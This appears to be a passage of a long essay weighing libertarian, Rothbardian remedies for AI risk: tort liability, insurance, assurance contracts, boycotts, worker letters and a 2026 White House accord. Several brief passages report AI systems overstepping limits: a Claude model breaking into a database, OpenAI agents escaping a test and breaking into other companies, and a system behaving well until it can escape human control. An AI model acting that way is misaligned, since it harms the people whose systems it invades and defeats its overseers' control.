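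Absolutists can't solve this by having a court set the price. If the risk violates people's rights, the company needs their consent, and it can't buy the right to endanger someone who refuses to sell. Otherwise, the company owes them nothing, and a court that made it pay would be robbing it. Compulsory apocalypse insurance is therefore unjust either way. An absolutist could accept such insurance only as an offer that each person was free to turn down. Soares would prefer AI companies' trading partners, rather than a state, to insist on it.

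Soares would also let companies borrow against their future success. The reader who estimated the bill thought this could make the payments meaningless. A company that planned to keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest could raise humanity's share from 90% to 91%, call the extra 1% its premium, and go on endangering everyone as before. A Rothbardian could also object that the company can't pay with galaxies it doesn't own, and it doesn't own them until it has homesteaded them.

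### Nobody to sue and nobody able to pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Weil says liability policies currently reach about $10 billion. If an AI system kills a million people and the damages are $10 million per death, the total is $10 trillion, and the policy covers 0.1% of it. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, a bigger one costs it nothing more, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't discourage it from risking ten million deaths rather than one million.

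Rothbard would also let courts make wrongdoers work off their debts. An engineer who earned $1 million a year and gave all of it to the victims' families would need ten million years to pay off a debt of $10 trillion.

Nobody can sue if everyone dies, but the usual reply is that people can sue over smaller harms first. For example, the owner of a database that a Claude model broke into in 2026 could claim the cost of cleaning up. If the break-in is still going on, Rothbard lets the owner ask a court for an injunction to stop it. Such cases would also put facts about the systems on record, which insurers could use to set premiums.

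This reply is reasonable for ordinary accidents but works less well for extinction, because damages limited to the harm already done would be too small to make a company abandon a dangerous system. A company that pays $100,000 for a break-in has a good reason to prevent break-ins, but not to cancel a system that might earn it billions.

Weil's punitive damages would give it a stronger reason, but only if near misses are common. He says that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If that sum is $10 billion, they can cover $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. At the same rate, eight billion lives would come to $80 quadrillion, so the courts would need eight million near misses before a catastrophe that killed everyone. They would still need 80,000 if insurers could cover $1 trillion, a figure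 Weil uses in his paper.

There may also be no near misses to sue over before a catastrophe. Weil notes that a system with a better grasp of its situation might behave well until it could break free of human control.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) still argues that lawsuits should be the main way to govern AI, not just a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. But if near misses turned out to be rare, he would consider requiring companies to get approval before they release a system, as drug companies do. An absolutist, who has already given up the punitive damages, can't fall back on required approval either.

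### A million small harms

Bryan Caplan finds a similar weakness in Rothbard's rules on pollution. In *Bet On It Book Club*, he recalls that Rothbard first wanted the courts to ban air pollution as aggression. His 1982 rules kept that principle but made it nearly useless. Caplan argues that if a million people pollute at once, nobody can prove that any one of them caused a particular illness, so all of them can go on polluting.

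The same could happen with AI agents. A million of them, run by thousands of companies, might keep querying a hospital's computers until the computers crash and a patient dies. Each agent would have contributed almost nothing to the crash. If the companies had planned it together, Rothbard would make each one liable for the whole loss. Without such a plan, the patient's family would have to sue each company separately and prove how much of the harm it caused.

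A Mises Institute article on climate change argues that if the oil company Chevron caused 3.5% of the warming that flooded a woman's garden, it should pay 3.5% of the damage, but she would first have to prove that beyond reasonable doubt. Rothbard knew that victims of pollution could seldom prove their case. If they could not, he wrote, "we must assent uncomplainingly", because he would rather let an aggressor go free than use force against an innocent person.

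One of Caplan's readers replied that people can measure any harmful pollution and trace it to its source, and mentioned squads that once tracked down bad smells so that the victims could sue. Tracing may well work better for AI agents than for smoke, since investigators can read logs. But the reader would also let groups sue over harm that appears only in statistics, which Rothbard's standard of proof forbids.

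Rothbard has a cleverer solution for car exhaust. If all roads were private, people who lived nearby could sue the road's owner for the fumes that drifted off it, and the owner would ban dirty cars to protect himself. Victims of AI agents could similarly sue the data centre that the agents ran in, and its owner would start checking what his customers were running, which would be very useful. But the road's owner pays for fumes he neither produced nor ordered, so Rothbard here accepts something very close to the vicarious liability he condemns. He can therefore also hold an AI company responsible for its agents.

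### The law in 2026, and who gets a subsidy

American law gives victims of AI less than Weil wants. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, victims have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which require malice or recklessness. The Constitution also limits how far punitive damages may exceed the victim's loss. Weil described the law this way in 2024, and Salib and Goldstein still list his plan among proposals in 2026. Judges could extend strict liability, the rule for dynamite and tigers, to AI without waiting for Congress.

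Courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her son's suicide. Rothbard would probably have dismissed the case, because he didn't count words as a physical invasion.

The European Union has gone further. Its 2024 directive on product liability counts software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they were careful. The directive gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law. Victims must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but a court may presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. Rothbard would call this presumption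 convicting people on a probability. Only individuals can claim, so a company that owned a mill would get nothing. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

Insurers are cautious about covering AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general business cover. In Britain, a 2018 Act makes a car's insurer pay the victims of accidents the car causes while driving itself. But insurers have decades of data on car accidents and none on superintelligent systems.

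Libertarians who oppose subsidies should also oppose laws that cap what AI companies owe to strangers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear plants. Above the cap, the victims bear the loss so that the plant can operate more cheaply. An absolutist can object more simply that the legislature has cancelled a debt owed to someone else. A company may still agree on a cap with its own customers, but that agreement does not bind strangers.

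Not every law that limits liability is a subsidy, though. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from lawsuits over crimes other people commit with their guns. Rothbard would reach the same result without the law, since he blames the person who fires the gun.

Limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, is a harder case. Soares calls it a subsidy for taking risks. Rothbard once called limited liability for torts an unjust privilege, though he thought it made little practical difference. But by Rothbard's sixth rule, a pensioner who owns three shares in an AI company would owe the mill nothing even without limited liability, because he didn't run the agent or tell anyone to run it.

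An absolutist could accept part of what Anthropic proposed in 2024 for SB 1047, a California AI bill. According to Weil, the company asked lawmakers to hold companies liable for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing rules beforehand, and only if a company's safety plan fell short of best practice. Rothbard would agree that the state should wait until someone's rights are violated, but he would not excuse companies that followed best practice, because their victims have lost just as much. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

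## What could people do together without coercing anyone?

Victims can usually sue only after someone has harmed them. To reduce a danger earlier without using force against anyone who hasn't attacked them, people can pay for protection or refuse to deal with whoever is creating the danger. Rothbard and his allies have written a great deal about paying for protection, because they want people to pay voluntarily even for police and armies.

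### Protection for paying members

A defence association is a group or firm that protects its paying members and cannot tax or forbid rivals. In the Mises Institute's *Power and Market*, Rothbard says such firms may not coerce anyone who hasn't violated another person's rights. According to the *Bet On It Book Club* summary, he expected police firms to sell subscriptions and hire courts to settle their disputes.

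Friedman explains that a private agency has only the rights its customers already have. An agency that locks up the wrong man has to compensate him, just as you would if you had locked him up yourself. By contrast, someone who sues the police for false arrest has to show both that he was innocent and that the officer had no reason to suspect him.

A defence association could guard its members' computers against AI, trace an AI agent that broke in, and cut it off. The association could also use force against the agent's developer if his work already amounted to an attack. But it could not search his laboratory on a hunch or make his staff testify.

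Friedman admits that private agencies might not enforce libertarian rules. They would sell whatever law customers would pay for, so if nearly everyone hated heroin enough, agencies would ban it. He expects few such bans, because people will usually pay more to be left alone than others will pay to interfere. By the same reasoning, agencies might ban dangerous AI research. If a company would pay up to $1 trillion to carry on, everyone else on Earth could match that for $125 each. Rothbard would call the ban aggression if the company had attacked nobody, however much its opponents paid.

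Friedman also expects laws to vary from place to place, with heroin legal in New York and illegal in most of the country. Such variation might work for heroin, but an AI developer could move to wherever his work was legal and still endanger everyone.

In an essay for the Mises Institute, Hans-Hermann Hoppe proposes that insurance companies supply defence. He argues that an insurer that has to pay for burglaries has a good reason to prevent them. It would also have to forbid its customers to provoke anyone, since it could hardly insure people who start fights. Known aggressors would therefore find no insurer and end up isolated and weak. Refusing insurance could work well against a company whose systems had repeatedly broken into other people's computers, but a company with a clean record might easily get insurance just before its first disaster.

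*On the Conspicuous Absence of Private Defense* (Newhard 2016) considers five possible reasons why private police and courts of this kind don't exist. For example, customers may not want them, or armed firms may have too little incentive to refrain from aggression. Newhard thinks anarchism would be permanently unworkable only if the reason were economic.

### Why pay if your neighbours will?

A dam, like asteroid defence, is a public good. Unlike a burglar alarm, which protects the person who buys it, a dam protects every farmer in the valley, including those who paid nothing. Each farmer is therefore tempted to free-ride by leaving the cost to the others. If they all do this, nobody builds the dam, even if it would be worth far more to them than it costs.

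Friedman calls national defence "the hard problem" because it is a public good for hundreds of millions of people. Insurance doesn't solve it. Suppose a million households each face a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in an attack each year, so insurance costs at least $1,000 a year. A defence system costing $200 per household would cut the chance to 0.2% and the cost of insurance to $200. An insurer that paid for the system would have to charge $400, still much less than $1,000. But a rival that paid nothing towards it could charge $200, because the system would protect its customers too. Everyone would switch to the rival, and the insurer that paid for the system would go bankrupt.

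Hoppe's partial answer is that attackers choose their targets, so every property faces its own risk and every owner can buy his own protection. He thinks war harms everyone in an area, as an earthquake does, only because states fight it. His argument is plausible for burglars and gangs, but an AI system that killed everyone would be at least as indiscriminate as an earthquake, even if no state were involved.

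Friedman looks for other ways to pay for national defence. Charities already raise money for public goods, and people feel obliged to tip taxi drivers they will never meet again. Around 1970, Americans gave about $2 billion a year in tips, while he thought a minimal national defence would cost $20 billion to $40 billion. He also considers a contract under which everyone pays if everyone else does, but a single secret supporter of the enemy could wreck it by refusing to sign. He concludes that voluntary defence may be possible, but nobody has proved it will work.

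### Ten people and a $700 project

The economist Alex Tabarrok is more hopeful about contracts. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) imagines a town that must build a six-foot dike before the river floods. A resident might stay home because he fears that too few others will come and his work will be wasted, or because he expects enough people to come without him.

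Under an assurance contract, people pledge to help but only have to do so if enough others pledge too, which addresses the fear of wasted effort. Crowdfunding sites work this way and return the money if a project misses its target. People can still gain by free riding, unless the mayor announces that work on the dike will start only if everyone comes. Then a single absence cancels the dike, so nobody can stay at home and still be protected by it. But anyone who expects even one neighbour to stay away has no reason to come, and his own absence then confirms what other pessimists expected.

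Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract pays people a bonus for signing if the plan fails. He gives an example in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), which runs as follows if we lower the cost of the project so that the organiser can make a profit. Ten people each value a $700 project at $100. Each is asked to pledge $80, which the organiser collects only if all ten sign. If anyone refuses, the organiser pays $5 to each person who signed. One of the ten, Anna, faces these results:

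| | All nine others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Anna signs | gains $20 ($100 − $80) | gains $5 |
| Anna refuses | gains nothing | gains nothing |

Anna does better by signing, no matter what she expects the others to do, and the same is true of everyone else, so all ten sign. The organiser collects $800 and keeps $100, and nobody receives the $5.

This works because the project can't go ahead without Anna. Suppose the organiser needs only nine signatures, which would still bring in $720. If all nine others sign, Anna should refuse, since she then gets the project for nothing and gains $100 instead of $20. She should still sign if exactly eight others do, because the project then needs her signature, or if fewer do, because the project fails and she gets the bonus. The project may well go ahead with nine people paying, but each of the ten would prefer to be the one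 who doesn't pay.

An organiser can't make a project depend on everyone signing when the group is large. If each of 1,000 people is 99.9% likely to sign, the chance that they all do is about 37%, and for a million people it is practically zero. The organiser also doesn't know how much each person values the project. If everyone values it at $100 or more, he can safely ask each person for $80, but some people may not want it at all.

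The essay *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* calculates how much this uncertainty limits fundraising. If people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the money an organiser can expect to raise grows only with the square root of the number of people. Tabarrok had thought it would grow in proportion to the number of people, which the essay attributes to a mathematical error. With a maximum of $100, a group of 100 people would provide about $200 on average for a project worth $5,000 to them in total, and a million people would provide about $20,000 for one worth $50 million. A reader who had co-written a paper on these contracts agreed that they raise little from groups much larger than 100, and said that organisers would still need a benefactor.

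If everyone accepts that the danger is real, a contract to prevent extinction could avoid this problem, because nearly everyone values staying alive at far more than $80. But someone who thinks the danger from AI is imaginary will pay nothing for protection against it, however much he values his life.

There is little evidence from practice. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that refund bonuses work in laboratory experiments. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023) lists four attempts outside the laboratory, of which one clearly succeeded, raising $300 from 20 people. A contract to pay for a book review got nine of the ten pledges it needed. The essay's own appeal for $629 to build a website for such contracts reached its target.

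### Who would pay for the rocket?

In February 2011, Volokh's doubts about an asteroid tax set off an argument on the Extropy mailing list about whether people would pay for asteroid defense without one. Anderson (2011), in *META*, expected insurers to sell cover against asteroids and then spend money on stopping them to avoid paying claims. Anderson added that a charity could help too, since 25 cents from every American would exceed what NASA was then spending on the search for dangerous asteroids.

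Sullivan (2011), in *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, asked who would buy insurance against the end of the world. He added that people could already donate their 25 cents, and that libertarians can assume less government but not "magically more altruistic people". Anderson could reasonably reply that people who already pay taxes for NASA see less need to donate, but that would not answer the objection to insurance.

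With Tabarrok's contract, it seems better to ask fewer people for more money each. If the rocket costs $10 billion, an organiser could ask 100 rich people and companies for $100 million each and require all of them to sign. Each would know, as Anna does, that the plan depended on their signature.

But each of them must also believe that the organiser will really cancel the rocket if one person refuses. The organiser of a street party can easily cancel it, but the organiser of the rocket would die with everyone else if he cancelled, so after a refusal he would surely look for another donor. Anyone who realises this can refuse and let someone else pay. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in one of the four attempts, which was meant to raise play money for a new feature on a website. It missed its target, and the developers built the feature anyway.

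Voluntary action suits asteroid defense fairly well, because one generous billionaire could pay for the whole rocket. Donors can similarly fund AI safety research, or fixes to the software that AI agents break into, and everyone benefits even if most people give nothing. Paying developers to stop is riskier, because others might start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid to stop too.

### Refusing to deal

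People can also refuse to have anything to do with a developer. In a chapter that the Mises Institute reprinted, Rothbard defends boycotts as a way to act against people whose conduct is immoral but violates nobody's rights. Boycotts suit an absolutist who thinks that AI developers are reckless but have attacked nobody.

Rothbard allows secondary boycotts too, in which people refuse to buy from firms that deal with the target. So patients could ask their hospital to drop an AI company, and go elsewhere if it refused. But protesters may not block the entrance to a data centre or threaten people who go in. Developers are also free to refuse to deal with others, and Rothbard would let them blacklist engineers who organise against them.

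A customer boycott suffers from free riding, since each customer gives up a useful product and hardly affects the company. Suppliers can do much more. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips. If it refused to supply anyone who sold chips to a particular AI developer, that developer would have serious trouble building a larger system.

Suppliers could also set conditions instead of refusing to sell. A chipmaker might sell only to developers who let outside inspectors see what they are training. Rothbard thinks a seller may keep some ownership rights in what he sells, as when an inventor sells a mousetrap but not the right to copy it. On that theory, a chipmaker could keep the right to use its chips for certain kinds of training, and the restriction would also bind second-hand buyers.

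Investors could similarly make their funding conditional on safety tests. Hoppe suggests that insurers could charge less to customers who avoid contact with government officials, whom he considers dangerous. Insurers could also charge less to firms that avoid a reckless developer.

But all these people have to want to do it, and the companies with the most power to stop a developer are often those that earn the most from him. A chipmaker that turns away a large customer loses billions, and its shareholders may replace the managers.

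### What can the developers' own staff do?

A company can't build an AI system if the people who know how to build it refuse. One engineer who objects may lose her job, but 200 who object together are harder to replace. Organizing a joint refusal is difficult because somebody has to speak first.

*Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) adapts the assurance contract to this problem. An organiser collects signatures in private and publishes them only if enough people sign to protect one another. If too few sign, he destroys the list.

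In Cashman's example, one employee has already signed a public letter, and four colleagues agree with her. One will sign if the letter would then have at least two names, another if it would have at least three, and the last two only if it would have at least five. An open letter stops at three names, because either of the last two would be only the fourth. If those two sign a private list instead, their names can be published together, bringing the total to five.

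Engineers could use the same method to resign together, which violates nobody's rights. But a mass resignation may only move the work to a rival, and it will hurt a company less as AI systems take over more of its research.

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees have urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on how the armed forces may use AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. An absolutist can fully support that letter, since the signatories were only asking their own employers to refuse a customer.

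The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026, is harder for him to support. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if necessary. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

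Signing the letter is not aggression, and much of what its signatories want could be done privately. Companies could pay for tools that show whether a rival has paused, and admit one another's inspectors. An absolutist would object if the government taxed people to pay for the tools, or used the tools to stop a developer who had attacked nobody.

However, the signatories have a good reason to turn to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into at least two other companies, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. So a company can stop by itself, but if its rivals carry on, it loses ground and the danger remains.

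### Is the White House accord voluntary?

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

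An absolutist should welcome a company's decision to hire an auditor, but only if nobody forced it to. There is some reason to doubt that such decisions are voluntary. In June the government announced a "voluntary framework" for seeing the most capable models before release, and the executive order behind it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not offer again until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

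If a gang breaks a shopkeeper's windows in June and asks him for a contribution in September, he doesn't give it freely, even if nobody mentions the windows. Anthropic was in a similar position when it signed the accord, and the other companies had seen what happened to Anthropic.

But the government's power to punish people can't by itself make an agreement involuntary, or nobody could freely sell the government pencils. Whether this agreement was voluntary depends on whether the companies signed because they feared punishment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown that same month, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed him (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). They may well have wanted auditors anyway, in which case the threat made no difference to their decision.

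What happens when a company misses the deadline may be better evidence of whether its commitment was voluntary. It probably was if the company suffers only bad publicity, but it was an order if the Commerce Department then blocks the company's models. An absolutist who likes the commitments could ask the companies to make them to one another or to their insurers instead, with each company putting down a deposit that it would lose if it broke them.

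It is less clear whether the Pentagon coerced Anthropic. It labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic refused to let it use AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Rothbard lets customers stop buying from a company and press other firms to do the same. If the Pentagon only told its own suppliers what to use on its contracts, it did something close to a secondary boycott. But unlike a private boycotter, the Pentagon spends money taken from taxpayers, some of whom agree with Anthropic.

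### What governments could stop doing

Absolutists can ask a government to stop helping AI developers, though they can't ask it to tax or ban AI development. Friedman opposes subsidies and loan guarantees because governments pay for them with money taken by force, and that objection covers subsidies for chip factories and data centres. A government that seizes a farm for a company's data centre or power line also violates the farmer's rights, even if it pays him the market price. The farmer may refuse to sell for any reason, including fear of what the company is building.

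The most important step may be to ask the army not to buy AI systems that nobody can control. An absolutist can make this request, just as Rothbard wanted governments to give up nuclear weapons.

Governments could also stop applying antitrust law to developers who agree to slow down together. Such an agreement may be illegal if it keeps a product off the market, but an absolutist would see it as several owners deciding what to do with their own computers.

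The same principle also rules out policies that slow AI down, such as export controls on chips, zoning laws that keep data centres out of towns, and taxes on AI companies. If governments withdrew from AI completely, developers would lose public money but gain freedom to build, and it is hard to say which would matter more. An absolutist who fears AI can at least campaign against the subsidies first, since his theory doesn't require him to fight every injustice at once.

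### One developer who refuses

Voluntary methods are much better at finding a single volunteer than at getting everyone to agree. One donor can be enough to stop an asteroid, but preventing an AI disaster may require every developer to stop.

Suppose ten companies could each build a system that might kill everyone. They could sign an assurance contract under which each stops if the other nine do. Rothbard thinks courts should not enforce a bare promise, so each company would have to put down a large deposit that it would lose if it started again. But a company that expects to earn trillions might give up its deposit, and an eleventh company could start up without signing anything. If each of the ten independently has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that they all do is only about 35%. A pause also makes cheating more tempting, because a company that carries on will have no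 competitors.

Absolutists can reply that a ban has the same weakness, because a law in one country doesn't bind developers in another, and governments race against one another just as companies do. This is true, but a government can stop every developer in its territory, including those who would never sign a voluntary agreement. If most of the companies able to build such a system are in two or three countries, a treaty between those countries needs far fewer willing parties than an agreement among the companies.

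A better reply is that a holdout needs other people to sell him chips and electricity, rent him buildings and work as his engineers. A few large suppliers could therefore stop him without force, by refusing to deal with him. Such a boycott works only while dangerous systems are expensive to build. Huemer worries about technologies cheap enough for one person to use at home, and a boycott wouldn't stop someone who already owned everything he needed.

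Absolutists can also say that they don't have to rely on persuasion for ever. Defence associations may use force if a holdout's system starts to attack people, or if his own tests show that it will. Refusing to deal with him might delay him long enough for them to find this out. But the evidence may come too late, and until it comes the associations must not use force against him.

Hoppe would add that states are more dangerous than the companies they regulate. A government can make taxpayers pay for its aggression, so he expects it to take greater risks than a firm that must pay for its own. A state strong enough to stop every private developer might decide to build the system itself. That is a serious reason to fear giving a state such power, though it doesn't show that voluntary refusal would stop the last company.

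Friedman considers what he would do if he had abolished every other part of the government and found that only taxes could pay for defence against foreign states. He would still regard the government as a criminal organisation, but he would rather pay taxes to Washington than to Moscow, because "the rates are lower". He says he would leave tax-funded defence in place for the time being and look for a voluntary replacement.

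An absolutist could treat a government's limits on dangerous AI in much the same way. He must not enforce them, vote money for them or call them just. But the non-aggression principle only forbids him to use force against people who have attacked nobody. It doesn't require him to stop others from doing so. He could therefore make those limits the last laws he tries to repeal, and be glad in the meantime that someone else is enforcing them.
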